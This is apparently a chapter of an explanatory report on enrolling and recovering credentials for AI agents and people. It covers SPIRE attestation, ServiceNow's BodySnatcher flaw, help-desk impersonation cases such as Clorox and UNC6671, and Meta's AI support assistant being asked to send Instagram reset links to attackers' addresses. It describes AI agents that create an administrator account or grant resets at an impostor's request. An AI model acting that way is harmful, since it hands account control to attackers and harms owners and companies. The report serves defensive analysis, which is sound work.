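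SPIRE uses the same rule for a different reason. A server rented from AWS can obtain a signed document that names the machine and the account that rents it. Defakto's *AWS Identity Document* warns that any application on the machine can read this document, and that an attacker can present a copy from elsewhere while the machine is running. SPIRE therefore lets each AWS machine enroll only once, according to Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* (2026). A copy is useless after the real machine has enrolled, but an attacker who enrolls first obtains the machine's identity.

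The new machine also has to verify that it has reached the real certificate server, so administrators normally install a certificate on the machine beforehand. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists a setting, off by default, that skips this check and makes the machine trust whichever server answers first. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020) explains that an attacker who changes the list of issuers a program trusts can create any identity and have the program accept it.

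### Platform attestation with SPIRE

SPIRE's attestation has two stages, one for the machine and one for the program. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the procedure, which would go as follows if the kitchen firm used it for the purchasing assistant:

1. The administrator sets up a certificate server and writes a registration entry that lists the assistant's user account, software image and machine.
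2. A helper program on the rented machine asks AWS for the signed identity document and sends it to the certificate server.
3. The certificate server asks AWS to confirm the document, looks up further facts about the machine, and issues the helper a certificate of its own. This completes node attestation.
4. The certificate server sends the helper the registration entries that apply to this machine, and the helper obtains the matching certificates in advance.
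5. The assistant starts and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting any secret. The helper learns from the operating system which process is asking, looks up its user account and software image, and returns the certificate whose entry matches. This is workload attestation.

A registration entry can be quite specific. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives the example of a payments service that must meet conditions on four things: the machine's network security group, the service's section of the computing cluster, its service account and its exact software image. The certificates last an hour by default, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. Otsuka and colleagues report that HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, now accepts these certificates, so the assistant could use its certificate to fetch supplier passwords when it needs them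 instead of keeping them in a file.

The evidence is reliable only if the machine that supplies it has not been compromised. Cappos and colleagues note that the helper relies on facts from the operating system and other local software, and that it holds identities for every program the machine may host. An attacker who controls the operating system could therefore impersonate any of those programs. Programs request certificates through an interface that has no login of its own, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains, so the helper has to run on the same machine as they do.

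Vague registration entries are another weakness, and a serious one for AI agents. If an entry specifies only a user account, any program running under that account can get the identity. Many agents write and run small programs, usually under their own account and inside their own software image. A malicious script that an agent was tricked into running could therefore pass the same checks as the agent.

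The issuing software can also have bugs. A security advisory on GitHub describes a 2021 flaw in how SPIRE built names for AWS machines, which could let an attacker obtain an arbitrary identity within an organisation's system. For users who could not upgrade, the advisory's workaround was to stop building names from the descriptive tags on their machines.

Even a perfect check would establish only which software is running and where. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its model and its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. If the assistant reads its instructions from a separate file, someone could rewrite that file to favour one supplier, and the assistant would still receive its certificate every hour.

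### Linking an agent to its owner

A supplier that receives an order wants to know which program sent it and who will pay. Attestation can show that the purchasing assistant is the program somebody registered, but it doesn't establish the assistant's link to the kitchen firm. NIST recommends tying every agent's identifier to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

This link is often weaker than the link between the agent and its key. A service can test the key at every request, but it usually identifies the owner only once, from a click on an approval page, a name in a form or an email address. Ownership can also change without any technical event. If the administrator leaves, or the firm sells its parts business, the assistant's certificate keeps renewing automatically under the old owner's name.

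Standards for linking an agent's credential to its owner are at an early stage. *AIP* (2026), which proposes its own identity protocol for agents, reviews several drafts published early in 2026. One describes a credential that holds the identities of both the agent and its owner. It works when an agent deals directly with a service but doesn't cover agents that pass work to other agents. The authorization section of another draft contained only the words "TODO Security". For consumers, NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is in the early phases of looking at ways to tie an agent's credential to a person.

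Many organisations skip the link and let the agent log in as its owner. Members of the OpenID Foundation report that private equity firms have deployed assistants that read email and documents with a partner's login, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then record the agent's actions as the person's.

### The ServiceNow flaw

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run IT support and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from outside tools such as Slack, so employees can order equipment or report a fault without opening ServiceNow. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a business software security company, reported a flaw that let an outsider use the chatbot while posing as any employee of a ServiceNow customer. The flaw is CVE-2025-12420, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher.

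An outside tool had to present a static secret, and ServiceNow then matched the person using the tool to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it shipped them to every customer with the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it against all of them. ServiceNow matched the person by email address alone, without requiring a password, second factor or company login. Knowing an employee's email address doesn't prove that someone is that employee, but if an outsider gave the address, ServiceNow linked them to the employee's account and treated all later messages as the employee's.

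AppOmni found that the false link did limited harm by itself, because the attacker couldn't see any replies and could at most send the support staff a message that appeared to come from an administrator. The harm was much greater when the attacker could also reach an AI agent. ServiceNow had supplied its customers with an agent that could create records anywhere in the system, including the lists of users and their permissions. Costello posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the attacker was the one who gave it. Costello then set a password for the new account through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page, so the attack used both a false enrollment and a routine reset.

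In its description in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, ServiceNow agrees that somebody with no login could impersonate a user and do whatever that user could do. ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Its description leaves out the shared secret and the email address, details that come from AppOmni. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, according to its advisory, which is quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. The public record followed on 12 January 2026.

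BodySnatcher is a demonstrated weakness, but ServiceNow has no evidence that anyone exploited it before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US cybersecurity agency's assessment, in MITRE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), also lists exploitation as "none". AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but AppOmni sells protection to ServiceNow customers.

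ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the powerful agent. AppOmni argues that requiring a second factor during linking would have stopped the attack even if the secret had leaked. It also warns that customers may have built similar connections themselves.

### A reset repeats enrollment

After a loss, the issuer normally asks for the kind of evidence that served at enrollment, so the enrollment method largely determines who else can get a new credential:

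| First credential | What enrolling again takes | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret placed by hand | A login to the issuer's console | Anyone who takes over that login |
| One-time token | A new token from an administrator | Anyone who deceives the administrator or intercepts the token |
| Open self-registration | A new request | Anyone, but the new identifier has no history |
| Web address | Control of the website | Anyone who takes over the website or its domain |
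| Trust on first use | Someone to clear the old entry | Anyone who gets the entry cleared and claims the name first |
| Platform attestation | A restart on an approved machine | Anyone who controls the machine or the registration entries |

An agent's second enrollment usually takes place under worse conditions than its first. An administrator who sets up an agent on a quiet afternoon can check each step, but may later have to replace its credential at night while orders fail. For example, *Configuring SPIRE* describes a choice between keeping keys in memory, where a restart destroys them, and keeping them on disk, where a malicious program might read them. A machine that loses its key in a restart typically has to attest again, but on AWS it is allowed to attest only once. Someone must then clear the earlier record or start a new machine, and the quickest remedy may be to relax the rule.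 SPIRE reduces the need to attest again by letting a machine's helper renew its own certificate while the old one still works, because, in Vega's words, "some attestation methods are safe to use only once".

A weak enrollment route is dangerous for as long as it stays open. If an attacker has a 2% chance each year of getting through it, the figure used earlier for the marketplace's help desk, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, even if the agent's own key never leaks. The ServiceNow flaw was dangerous in this way because an outsider could link to an employee's account at any time, no matter how long ago the employee had joined.

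Closing the enrollment route after its first use prevents anyone from reusing it, but an agent that loses its key is then locked out. Automatic attestation avoids much of this trade-off because enrolling again is routine. It also repeats any mistake, so if a registration entry matches the wrong program, that program will get a new certificate every hour until somebody corrects the entry.

### Small operators and open-source agents

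Critics of strict enrollment reply that it would shut out small firms and independent developers. SPIRE needs its own servers and administrators, and the companies that *AIP* names as SPIRE users, including Uber, Stripe and Netflix, are far larger than a twelve-person repair firm. South adds that the method depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure on which an agent runs. Someone who runs a downloaded open-source agent on a laptop has no certificate server and may have changed the code, in which case it matches no published version. Zhou and colleagues note that programs on users' own computers can't reliably keep a shared secret either. Open registration lets these agents connect, while requiring attestation would probably exclude most of them.

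Strict enrollment can also make security worse, because a user who can't enroll an agent properly may give it their password instead. NIST warns that unless the secure path is also the easy path, consumers will keep sharing their credentials with agents. The service then can't tell the agent from the customer, which is worse than dealing with an anonymous agent that has its own identifier.

The objection is strong against requiring attestation everywhere, but weaker against careful checks on who owns an agent. Requiring a second factor at linking would have taken each employee of ServiceNow's customers a few seconds and required no new servers, and a small supplier could ask for the same. Surapani and colleagues suggest separating an agent's initial identity from its authority to act. A marketplace could apply this by letting any agent register and browse, and asking for proof of ownership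 only when the agent tries to spend money or use an existing customer's account.

Small firms can also rely on larger ones to issue credentials. The kitchen firm's server runs on AWS, which can supply a machine with temporary credentials, so the assistant may not need a permanent cloud key stored in a file. Other programs on the server might be able to obtain the same credentials, which is a reason to run only the assistant there. The OpenID Foundation expects smaller organisations to use shared trust services instead of building their own. Such a service would issue credentials to thousands of agents, and its support staff would have to decide what to do when an agent's owner called to say they had lost all their credentials.

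## Help desks that reset credentials for impostors

At a large company, an employee who loses a phone can call the IT help desk, answer a few questions and regain access to their accounts. Many companies pay an outside firm to run the desk, so the clerk may never have met any of the company's employees.

A help-desk clerk can usually set a new password, remove a lost second factor from an employee's account and register a new one. These powers bypass every authenticator because they change the login system's record of which devices belong to the employee. If an impostor persuades the clerk to replace the employee's hardware security key with a phone the impostor controls, the system will accept the phone and reject the key.

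### What clerks check

The clerk usually has to judge the caller from answers that other people could know. Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025), about a criminal group that overlaps with the one the press calls Scattered Spider, warns against relying on dates of birth or the last four digits of US social security numbers, because the group often has them. Mandiant prefers facts that only insiders know, or seeing the person live. But insider facts lose their value after a break-in, because the group searches the network for documents on how the company adds users and registers their devices, so its next call may be better informed.

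Clerks also work under time pressure. Wes (2026) writes in *The help desk is becoming the new intrusion broker*, a post for the security company AlphaHunt, that slowing every request hurts the business, while a desk focused only on closing tickets may hand lasting access to a convincing caller. This is a vendor's opinion, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a desk handles 2,000 reset requests a month, one of them from an impostor, and a stricter check wrongly turns away 5% of honest callers. The check then blocks about 100 employees for each impostor it might catch. Those employees complain the same day, while a successful fraud may go unnoticed for weeks and may never be traced to the call.

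### Two kinds of fraudulent call

News reports often use "help-desk attack" for two kinds of fraud. In one, the caller poses as an employee and asks the help desk for a credential reset. In the other, the caller poses as the help desk and persuades an employee to log in on a fake page. The help desk makes the mistake in the first and the employee makes it in the second, and different defences work against each.

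| | Caller poses as an employee | Caller poses as the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Person deceived | A clerk | An employee |
| What the caller obtains | A new password or second factor | The existing password and one approved login |
| What the caller needs first | Facts about the employee | The employee's phone number and a fake login page |
| Effect of a hardware security key | None, if the clerk can remove it | Blocks the fake page |

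Both frauds can end with the attacker's device registered as the employee's second factor. The attacker can then log in at will, and the company's records show an ordinary user with a new phone.

### Clorox and Cognizant

The most detailed public allegations about a deceived help desk come from a lawsuit that Clorox, an American maker of household products, filed on 22 July 2025 after a cyberattack in August 2023. It sued Cognizant, the IT services company that had run its service desk from 2013 to 2023. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* reports that the desk was supposed to verify callers through MyID, an internal Clorox system, and to notify the relevant staff after any reset. Clorox alleges that a criminal phoned the desk, posed as an employee and got past the checks twice in one day. It says that clerks gave out passwords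 and reset second factors. Its complaint includes partial transcripts of the calls and the line "Cognizant is on tape handing over the keys", which Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes.

Clorox shut down its systems, paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand for weeks. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* puts the claim at $380 million in damages, including $49 million in direct repair costs.

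Cognizant disputes its responsibility. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), it says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It has also called Clorox's defences inept. The case is still at an early stage. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, a ruling that doesn't establish what happened on the calls.

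If the allegations are true, Clorox had a sound procedure and the clerks skipped it. A written rule depends on every clerk following it on every call. Even a hurried clerk could not skip the check if the reset tool stayed locked until the employee confirmed the request in a system like MyID. Cognizant's reply also raises the fair question of how a caller with ordinary employees' credentials could do enough damage to stop a manufacturer's production.

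### Marks & Spencer, Co-op and MGM Resorts

Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), told Members of Parliament that attackers got in on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). They posed as a particular person, using that person's details, and the route involved a third party. Norman stressed that they had not just turned up and asked for a new password. He didn't mention a help desk in that answer, so the M&S case is strong evidence of impersonation but weaker evidence of a fraudulent reset.

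M&S noticed the intruders two days later, on the Saturday of the Easter weekend, and heard from them directly only after about a week. By then, Norman said, the systems were already compromised and would take weeks to rebuild whatever the company did. M&S estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Much of this came from its online shop, which lost roughly £10 million in profit a week while it was closed. M&S had shut down many of the systems itself to contain the attack, and more than half were unaffected. Norman said that 50,000 people, including contractors, work on the company's systems, and an attacker needs to succeed with only one of them.

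Co-op, another British retailer, was attacked in the same period. The Grocer reports that Co-op's general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, appeared before the same MPs. Norman believed that Co-op had also shut down its systems as a defence, probably more radically than M&S had.

Help-desk fraud became famous through an older case, the September 2023 attack that disrupted MGM Resorts' hotels and casinos in Las Vegas. The company told US regulators that it expected to lose about $100 million. The popular story that the attackers needed only a ten-minute call to the help desk came from people relaying the attackers' own boasts, so it is weaker evidence than the M&S testimony.

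### UNC6671, a group that poses as the help desk

In most of the campaigns that investigators described in 2026, the impostor calls an employee and poses as IT, instead of calling the help desk. The best-documented campaign is by an extortion group that Google tracks as UNC6671. According to Google's May 2026 report *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026), the group hires people to call employees, often on personal mobiles that the company's security tools don't cover. The caller claims to be from IT and says that everyone must move to a new login method. This story also gives the employee an innocent explanation for any security alert that follows.

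The employee then opens a page that imitates the company's single sign-on portal, which gives access to many applications with one login. As the employee enters the password, the attacker passes it to the real portal. When the portal asks for a second factor, the employee supplies the code or taps "approve", believing this is part of the setup. The attacker registers a new device on the account. Larsen and colleagues estimate that the group had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK, and in one case it downloaded more than a million files.

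Two news reports describe a further analysis that Google published in August 2026, which found that the group had retired the name BlackFile and carried on under four others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Links Redact Extortion Group to BlackFile Rebrand* reports that 18 of the group's Bitcoin wallets received about $10.69 million between 7 January and 12 May. SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions* reports that its opening demands typically ranged from $1 million to more than $3 million, and that it often accepted cuts of 50% to 75%. These sums are far smaller than the losses Clorox and M&S reported, partly because they include only what victims paid, and partly because stealing files harms a business less than halting its factories or its online shop.

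According to the August analysis, the group now fakes the help desk's real phone number on the employee's screen. It also uses hijacked mailboxes to reset passwords for company applications outside the single sign-on system, then deletes the confirmation messages. Maram and colleagues proposed "sticky" notifications to preserve this kind of warning.

Victims rarely confirm the details in public, but Goodwin's *hackers are calling the vishing campaign targeting financial institutions* (2026), a law firm's client note, reports that at least one large asset manager disclosed a breach from the campaign in a state filing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a similar campaign by another group reached one of Google's Salesforce databases, which held business contact details.

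IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) summarises research from Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the calls accelerated sharply around August 2026. Unit 42 also found that attackers sometimes return to the same organisation weeks after a failed attempt.

### One reset and many agents

An intruder in an ordinary employee's account can reach that person's files and applications, but an administrator's account is far more useful because it can create credentials for other identities, including AI agents. Markovic (2026), in *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access*, reports that callers in a closely related campaign most often target directors, vice presidents and other executives. Executives might not manage agents themselves, except in firms as small as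 the kitchen repair company.

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each agent's key has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year. On average the company loses one agent a year, and it is extremely unlikely to lose more than a handful. Now suppose the keys can't be stolen, but a single administrator can replace all of them, and an impostor has a 0.5% chance each year of getting that administrator's login reset. The average loss is still one agent a year, but the company now has a 0.5% chance of losing all 200 at once. With eight such administrators, each equally exposed, that chance rises to 3.9% a year and the average loss to nearly eight agents.

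No documented case seems to have gone that far. Google's May report on UNC6671 describes stolen files, emails and customer records, but mentions no keys created for agents. The published allegations against Cognizant concern employees' passwords and second factors. The closest demonstration used a flaw in ServiceNow. A researcher posing as an administrator got an AI agent to create a new administrator account, without needing a phone call.

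The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, because extortion groups can already get what they want from documents, and a new key in a log looks much like an administrator's routine work. Mandiant evidently expects attackers to create keys in cloud systems, since it tells companies to watch for newly created access keys and to revoke tokens and keys after a break-in. It also reports that UNC3944 searches victims' documents and spreadsheets for shared credentials, so an attacker could steal an agent's key from a spreadsheet without creating a new one.

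Cleaning up is harder too. Resetting the administrator's password shuts the intruder out of that login, but any static API keys the intruder made will work until somebody finds and disables each one. A company that doesn't know how many agents it has can't easily tell which keys are the intruder's.

### How well the defences work

The main advice comes from investigators who handle these break-ins, and it is based more on their experience than on controlled trials. How much each defence helps depends largely on the kind of call.

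In a callback, the clerk hangs up and rings the number on file, or asks for confirmation from a known company email address. This stops an impostor who has only the employee's personal details, but not one who has hijacked the employee's phone number or, like UNC6671, the mailbox. It also fails for honest employees who are calling because they lost their phone, and an impostor will ask for whatever alternative the desk offers them. Employees can likewise check a call from "IT" by hanging up and dialling the published help-desk number, which makes a faked caller ID useless.

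Requiring a manager's approval for a reset helps because someone who knows the employee is harder to fool than a stranger on a support desk. But an attacker who has hijacked the manager's account could approve the reset, and UNC6671 has been sending ransom notes from hijacked company email and Microsoft Teams accounts since at least March 2026. Approval also protects senior executives least, because they have few or no managers. Clorox's alleged rule that the desk should notify staff after a reset offers even less protection, because UNC6671 attackers register their device within moments of logging in.

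Mandiant advises verifying people on camera or in person, along with their identity documents, at least for privileged accounts. An office visit is probably the hardest help desk check for a remote criminal to pass, but it is impractical for staff who live far away. Reception staff also need to check documents, because impostors may come in person. TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign* reports Google's assessment that people possibly linked to another group went to victims' offices posing as IT technicians to copy data onto USB drives.

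A waiting period before a reset gives the real account holder time to object, and a few of the websites that Amft and colleagues tested imposed one. Few companies would accept a delay for every reset, though, because an employee who can't work for several days is expensive. A company could instead restore email at once but block the account from creating keys or changing other people's logins for a few days. The M&S intruders were inside for two days before anyone noticed, so a delay of a few hours might expire too soon, especially over a holiday weekend.

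Hardware security keys and passkeys resist phishing because they sign a message that includes the address of the website asking for it, so a signature made on a lookalike page doesn't work on the real portal. Google and Arctic Wolf, the security company behind the research that Markovic reports, both recommend them for this reason. They protect strongly against callers who pose as the help desk, but they protect against callers who pose as employees only if the company also limits who can remove a key or passkey.

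Help-desk staff also need these authenticators for their own logins, since an attacker who gets into a clerk's account doesn't need to deceive the clerk about anyone's identity. Larsen's *Tracking the Raccoon* describes a group that mainly attacks the outsourcing firms that serve large companies, but sometimes targets the companies' support staff directly, using live chat to send them to fake login pages.

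Mandiant also proposes requiring employees to log in with strong authentication before they change any authentication method. Most recoveries then become rotations, in which an employee uses a working credential to replace another. The rule does not cover employees who have lost every credential, but spare hardware keys make that less common.

Mandiant suggests switching off self-service resets of second factors during periods of high threat and sending every request to the help desk for closer scrutiny. This improves security only if the clerks' checks are stronger than the automatic ones. At a help desk like the one Clorox describes, it would send more requests to clerks who are unlikely to refuse them.

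For agents, the most useful measure is probably to separate the most powerful accounts from the company's ordinary login system, as Mandiant recommends for cloud consoles and other infrastructure. If the help desk can't reset the account that creates agents' keys, a deceived clerk can expose an employee's mail but not every agent. This raises the risk of lockout, because the help desk can't assist the honest administrator either. The kitchen firm could do something similar by instructing any outside IT company it uses never to reset the administrator's login based on a phone call, and by registering a spare hardware key and keeping it in a safe. AWS's own recovery rules would still apply, so the firm would also need to protect the inbox and the phone number.

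### Synthetic voices and AI callers

Criminals have managed without synthetic voices so far. UNC6671 pays human callers, and the caller to Clorox's service desk apparently didn't have to sound like any particular person. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers were using AI to make their reconnaissance and social engineering more productive.

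A cloned voice adds little when the clerk has never heard the employee speak. It matters more when a check depends on familiarity, such as when a manager approves a reset because the caller sounds like a colleague of ten years. Convincing synthetic video would similarly weaken on-camera checks, which Mandiant suggests for callers who may already know the employee's personal details. Checks that depend on possession hold up better, because even a persuasive caller needs the phone to answer a callback or the hardware key to pass a key check.

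AI callers may have a larger effect through the number of attempts they can make. Suppose a desk correctly refuses 99% of impostors. If the calls are independent, a criminal who makes 50 has about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and with 300 the chance is about 95%. Human callers cost money and get tired, which limits the number of attempts, while software can call hundreds of companies in parallel and try each one again weeks later. A single desk would presumably notice 300 suspicious calls, but a criminal who spreads them over 300 companies is harder to spot because each desk receives only one. Mandiant's suggested alert for a device or phone number that appears on several employees' accounts would help only within a single company.

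A help desk that screens out synthetic voices to stop impostors would also block legitimate AI agents. For example, a firm might let its AI purchasing assistant phone suppliers, and the assistant might call a supplier's help desk for a new password after being locked out. The clerk should expect an artificial voice on such a call, and would still have to find out whose agent was calling.

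## Account recovery run by AI assistants

AI can also handle support requests. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) describes how, until recently, support chatbots gave scripted answers and passed requests to change account data to a human, who decided whether to allow them. Assistants built on language models can now make these changes themselves. The best-documented failure of such an assistant happened in the spring of 2026 at Instagram, which Meta owns.

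### Meta's support assistant

Meta had good reason to automate recovery. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) conceded that the company's support had not always met expectations. It also reported that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year, and credited changes including better recognition of familiar devices and locations and an optional selfie video. A 30% relative rise could mean going from 30% to 39% or from 60% to 78%, and the figure predates the assistant's wide release.

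In March, Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant that can reset passwords and typically responds in under five seconds. The company also began offering it to people who could not log in, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. These are the hard cases because they require account recovery, whereas changing a password while logged in is only rotation.

Meta's *Customer support* product page also lists changing contact information among the assistant's tasks, available on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram. An account can be recovered through its email address, so an assistant that can both replace a credential and change that address can also change where the next replacement is sent.

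### The Instagram takeovers

On the last weekend of May 2026, intruders put pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Hackers also took short usernames, which they said could be resold for more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also names the cosmetics retailer Sephora as a victim.

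A video that hackers posted on Telegram appeared to show the method. The hacker made the connection seem to come from near the account owner's home, requested a password reset and asked Meta's assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code that allowed the reset.

Meta described the incident in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. Locked-out users could ask the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. The system should have refused if the address the person gave differed from the one on the account, but because of a bug it sent the link anyway.

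Opening a reset link shows that a person controls the inbox it was sent to. This is evidence that they own the account only if the inbox was already linked to that account. The hackers controlled the inboxes they named, so they could pass the remaining part of the check.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound. The count covered accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication (2FA), and had probably been entered by an outsider, though the real owners may have reset some of those passwords.

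The Maine form does not specify whether the total of 20,225 is worldwide, but the state figures suggest it is. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population, and Meta counted 67 affected users there. If the takeovers were spread evenly across the US, the US total would be about 6,700, so most of the 20,225 were probably in other countries. This estimate is rough because hackers looking for famous accounts may find fewer of them in small states.

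The start date is less certain. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Telegram messages reviewed by 404 Media suggested the flaw had existed for several months. The start date Meta gave is only four weeks after it released the assistant widely.

One reset could also give an intruder access to more than one account. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned affected users that intruders might have reached any Facebook or Threads account connected to their Instagram account.

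### Did two-factor authentication hold?

Meta said that an intruder with a reset password could log in only if the account's owner had not turned on 2FA. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers behind the video said the same. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, because Meta had an interest in downplaying the flaw and the hackers had an interest in exaggerating it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that hackers could still request resets for accounts with 2FA. This is consistent with Meta's statement, since changing a password does not remove the second factor.

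There is some contrary evidence. According to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, Jane Manchun Wong, a software researcher who used to work at Meta, reported losing a secondary account, which had 2FA, after Meta announced a fix. Users of one Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and that the assistant could still be reached in other ways. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* also reports attacks after the announcement.

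Some of these reports may describe Meta's own clean-up. The company forced new password resets on suspect accounts, and spokesperson Andy Stone warned that some users would receive reset notifications. This could explain why Wong's main account had a new password, but probably not why Wong lost the secondary one. Wong's case might involve another weakness, and one unexplained case is weak evidence against a claim that Meta and its attackers agree on.

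### Two explanations of the cause

Meta blames ordinary software. It told Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*) that some backend checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". In its notice to users, Meta blamed a bug in the recovery system and did not mention AI.

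Most press accounts focus on the chatbot. 404 Media reported in its headline that hackers "simply asked", and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* describes them as tricking the chatbot. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that makes a model disregard its instructions. In his view, the mistake was to connect a chatbot to the recovery process in a way that let one request take over an account.

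These explanations overlap. The hackers did simply ask, and a check did fail. The disagreement matters because each version calls for a different repair.

If Meta's explanation is right, the assistant worked like a web form. It passed on whatever address the person typed, and the system behind it should have rejected the request. An ordinary form connected to the same system would have had the same flaw, and a model better at spotting suspicious requests would have hidden the flaw without fixing it. The fix is to restore the check that compares the typed address with the one on file, and to test it.

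The video suggests instead that the assistant could add a new address to the account. The hacker's address would then already be on file when the reset began, and the comparison would succeed. Meta has promised to check addresses "against existing account information" before any reset. That would stop the attack Meta describes, but it would stop the attack in the video only if "existing" means on file before the conversation began. The fix for the attack in the video is to prevent the assistant from changing an account's address without proof from an address or device that was already registered.

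Four kinds of record would settle the question:

- The change history of a hijacked account would show whether the new address was added before the link went out.
- A list of the functions the assistant could call would show whether it had the power to edit contact details.
- A replay of the same request through an ordinary form would show whether the chatbot made any difference.
- The transcripts would show whether some requests failed because of their wording. If they did, the model was making decisions. If every request succeeded, nothing was.

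Meta presumably has all four, but its notices include none of them. Its letter describes the address as "unassociated" with the account when the link went out, which supports the company's version, while the video supports the other. Neither suggests that the hackers had to do much persuading, because the published request was short and polite, with no elaborate story.

The most likely explanation is therefore a missing check, but Meta's statement that the AI agent was not at fault understates the design's part in the failure. Whether Meta attributes the failure to the AI or to a code path, its designers chose to let the assistant accept a delivery address from someone who had proved nothing, in a tool meant for people who could not log in.

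### Separating conversation from authorisation

For assistants of this kind, security engineers often recommend letting the model talk to the customer but having fixed code outside the model decide whether to grant the reset. In this design, the customer explains the problem, and the model interprets the request and calls a reset function. The function looks up the account, checks the evidence and either grants or refuses the reset. The model then explains the result. The model can call the function repeatedly, but nothing the customer tells the model can change the function's decision.

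The rule exists because a model judges by reading text, and an impostor writes part of that text. Even a very good judge will probably make a mistake if an attacker can try often enough, as with AI callers who try one help desk after another. At five seconds a reply, an attacker could make 1,000 attempts in an evening.

The Instagram case is awkward for the rule, because on Meta's account the company had followed it. Fixed code was supposed to decide, and the fixed code was wrong. How the reset function takes its instructions also matters:

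| Design | If an impostor persuades the model | If the address check is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model weighs the evidence and grants the reset | The impostor gets the account | There is no separate check to lose |
| The model passes on an address and code compares it with the one on file | The code refuses | The impostor gets the account |
| The model names only the account, and code looks up the address | The owner gets an unwanted email | There is no typed address to check |

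Meta's description of its tool matches the second row. The design in the third row would have avoided the bug because it doesn't accept an address from the requester. That design also needs a rule for changing the address on file, or an attacker could register a new address and then request a valid reset.

Fixed code still has the advantage that its failures are easy to look for. A tester needs only to submit a reset request with an address that is not on the account and check that it is refused. A company can also set an alarm for any reset link sent to an address that was not on file, and such an alarm could have gone off on 17 April. There is no equally simple test for a model's judgement, since a model that refuses a request may later grant the same request worded differently.

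A team may fail to run even an easy test. When Meta launched the assistant, it promised that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems", according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. A team that thinks of its product as a chatbot may focus on what the chatbot tells people and put too little effort into the functions it calls.

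Two-factor authentication helped because it was a second fixed check, separate from the reset tool. The tool replaced the password, but the login page still asked for the second factor. This would not have protected the account if the assistant had also been able to remove a lost second factor, as clerks at many help desks can. An automated recovery tool should therefore restore at most one factor at a time, so that a single bug cannot give an attacker access to the account.

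The strongest objection to fixed checks is that they lock out honest users. Someone who has lost both their password and access to the inbox on file will fail an address comparison every time, yet these users need help most. Companies are therefore tempted to let an assistant use its discretion. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks.

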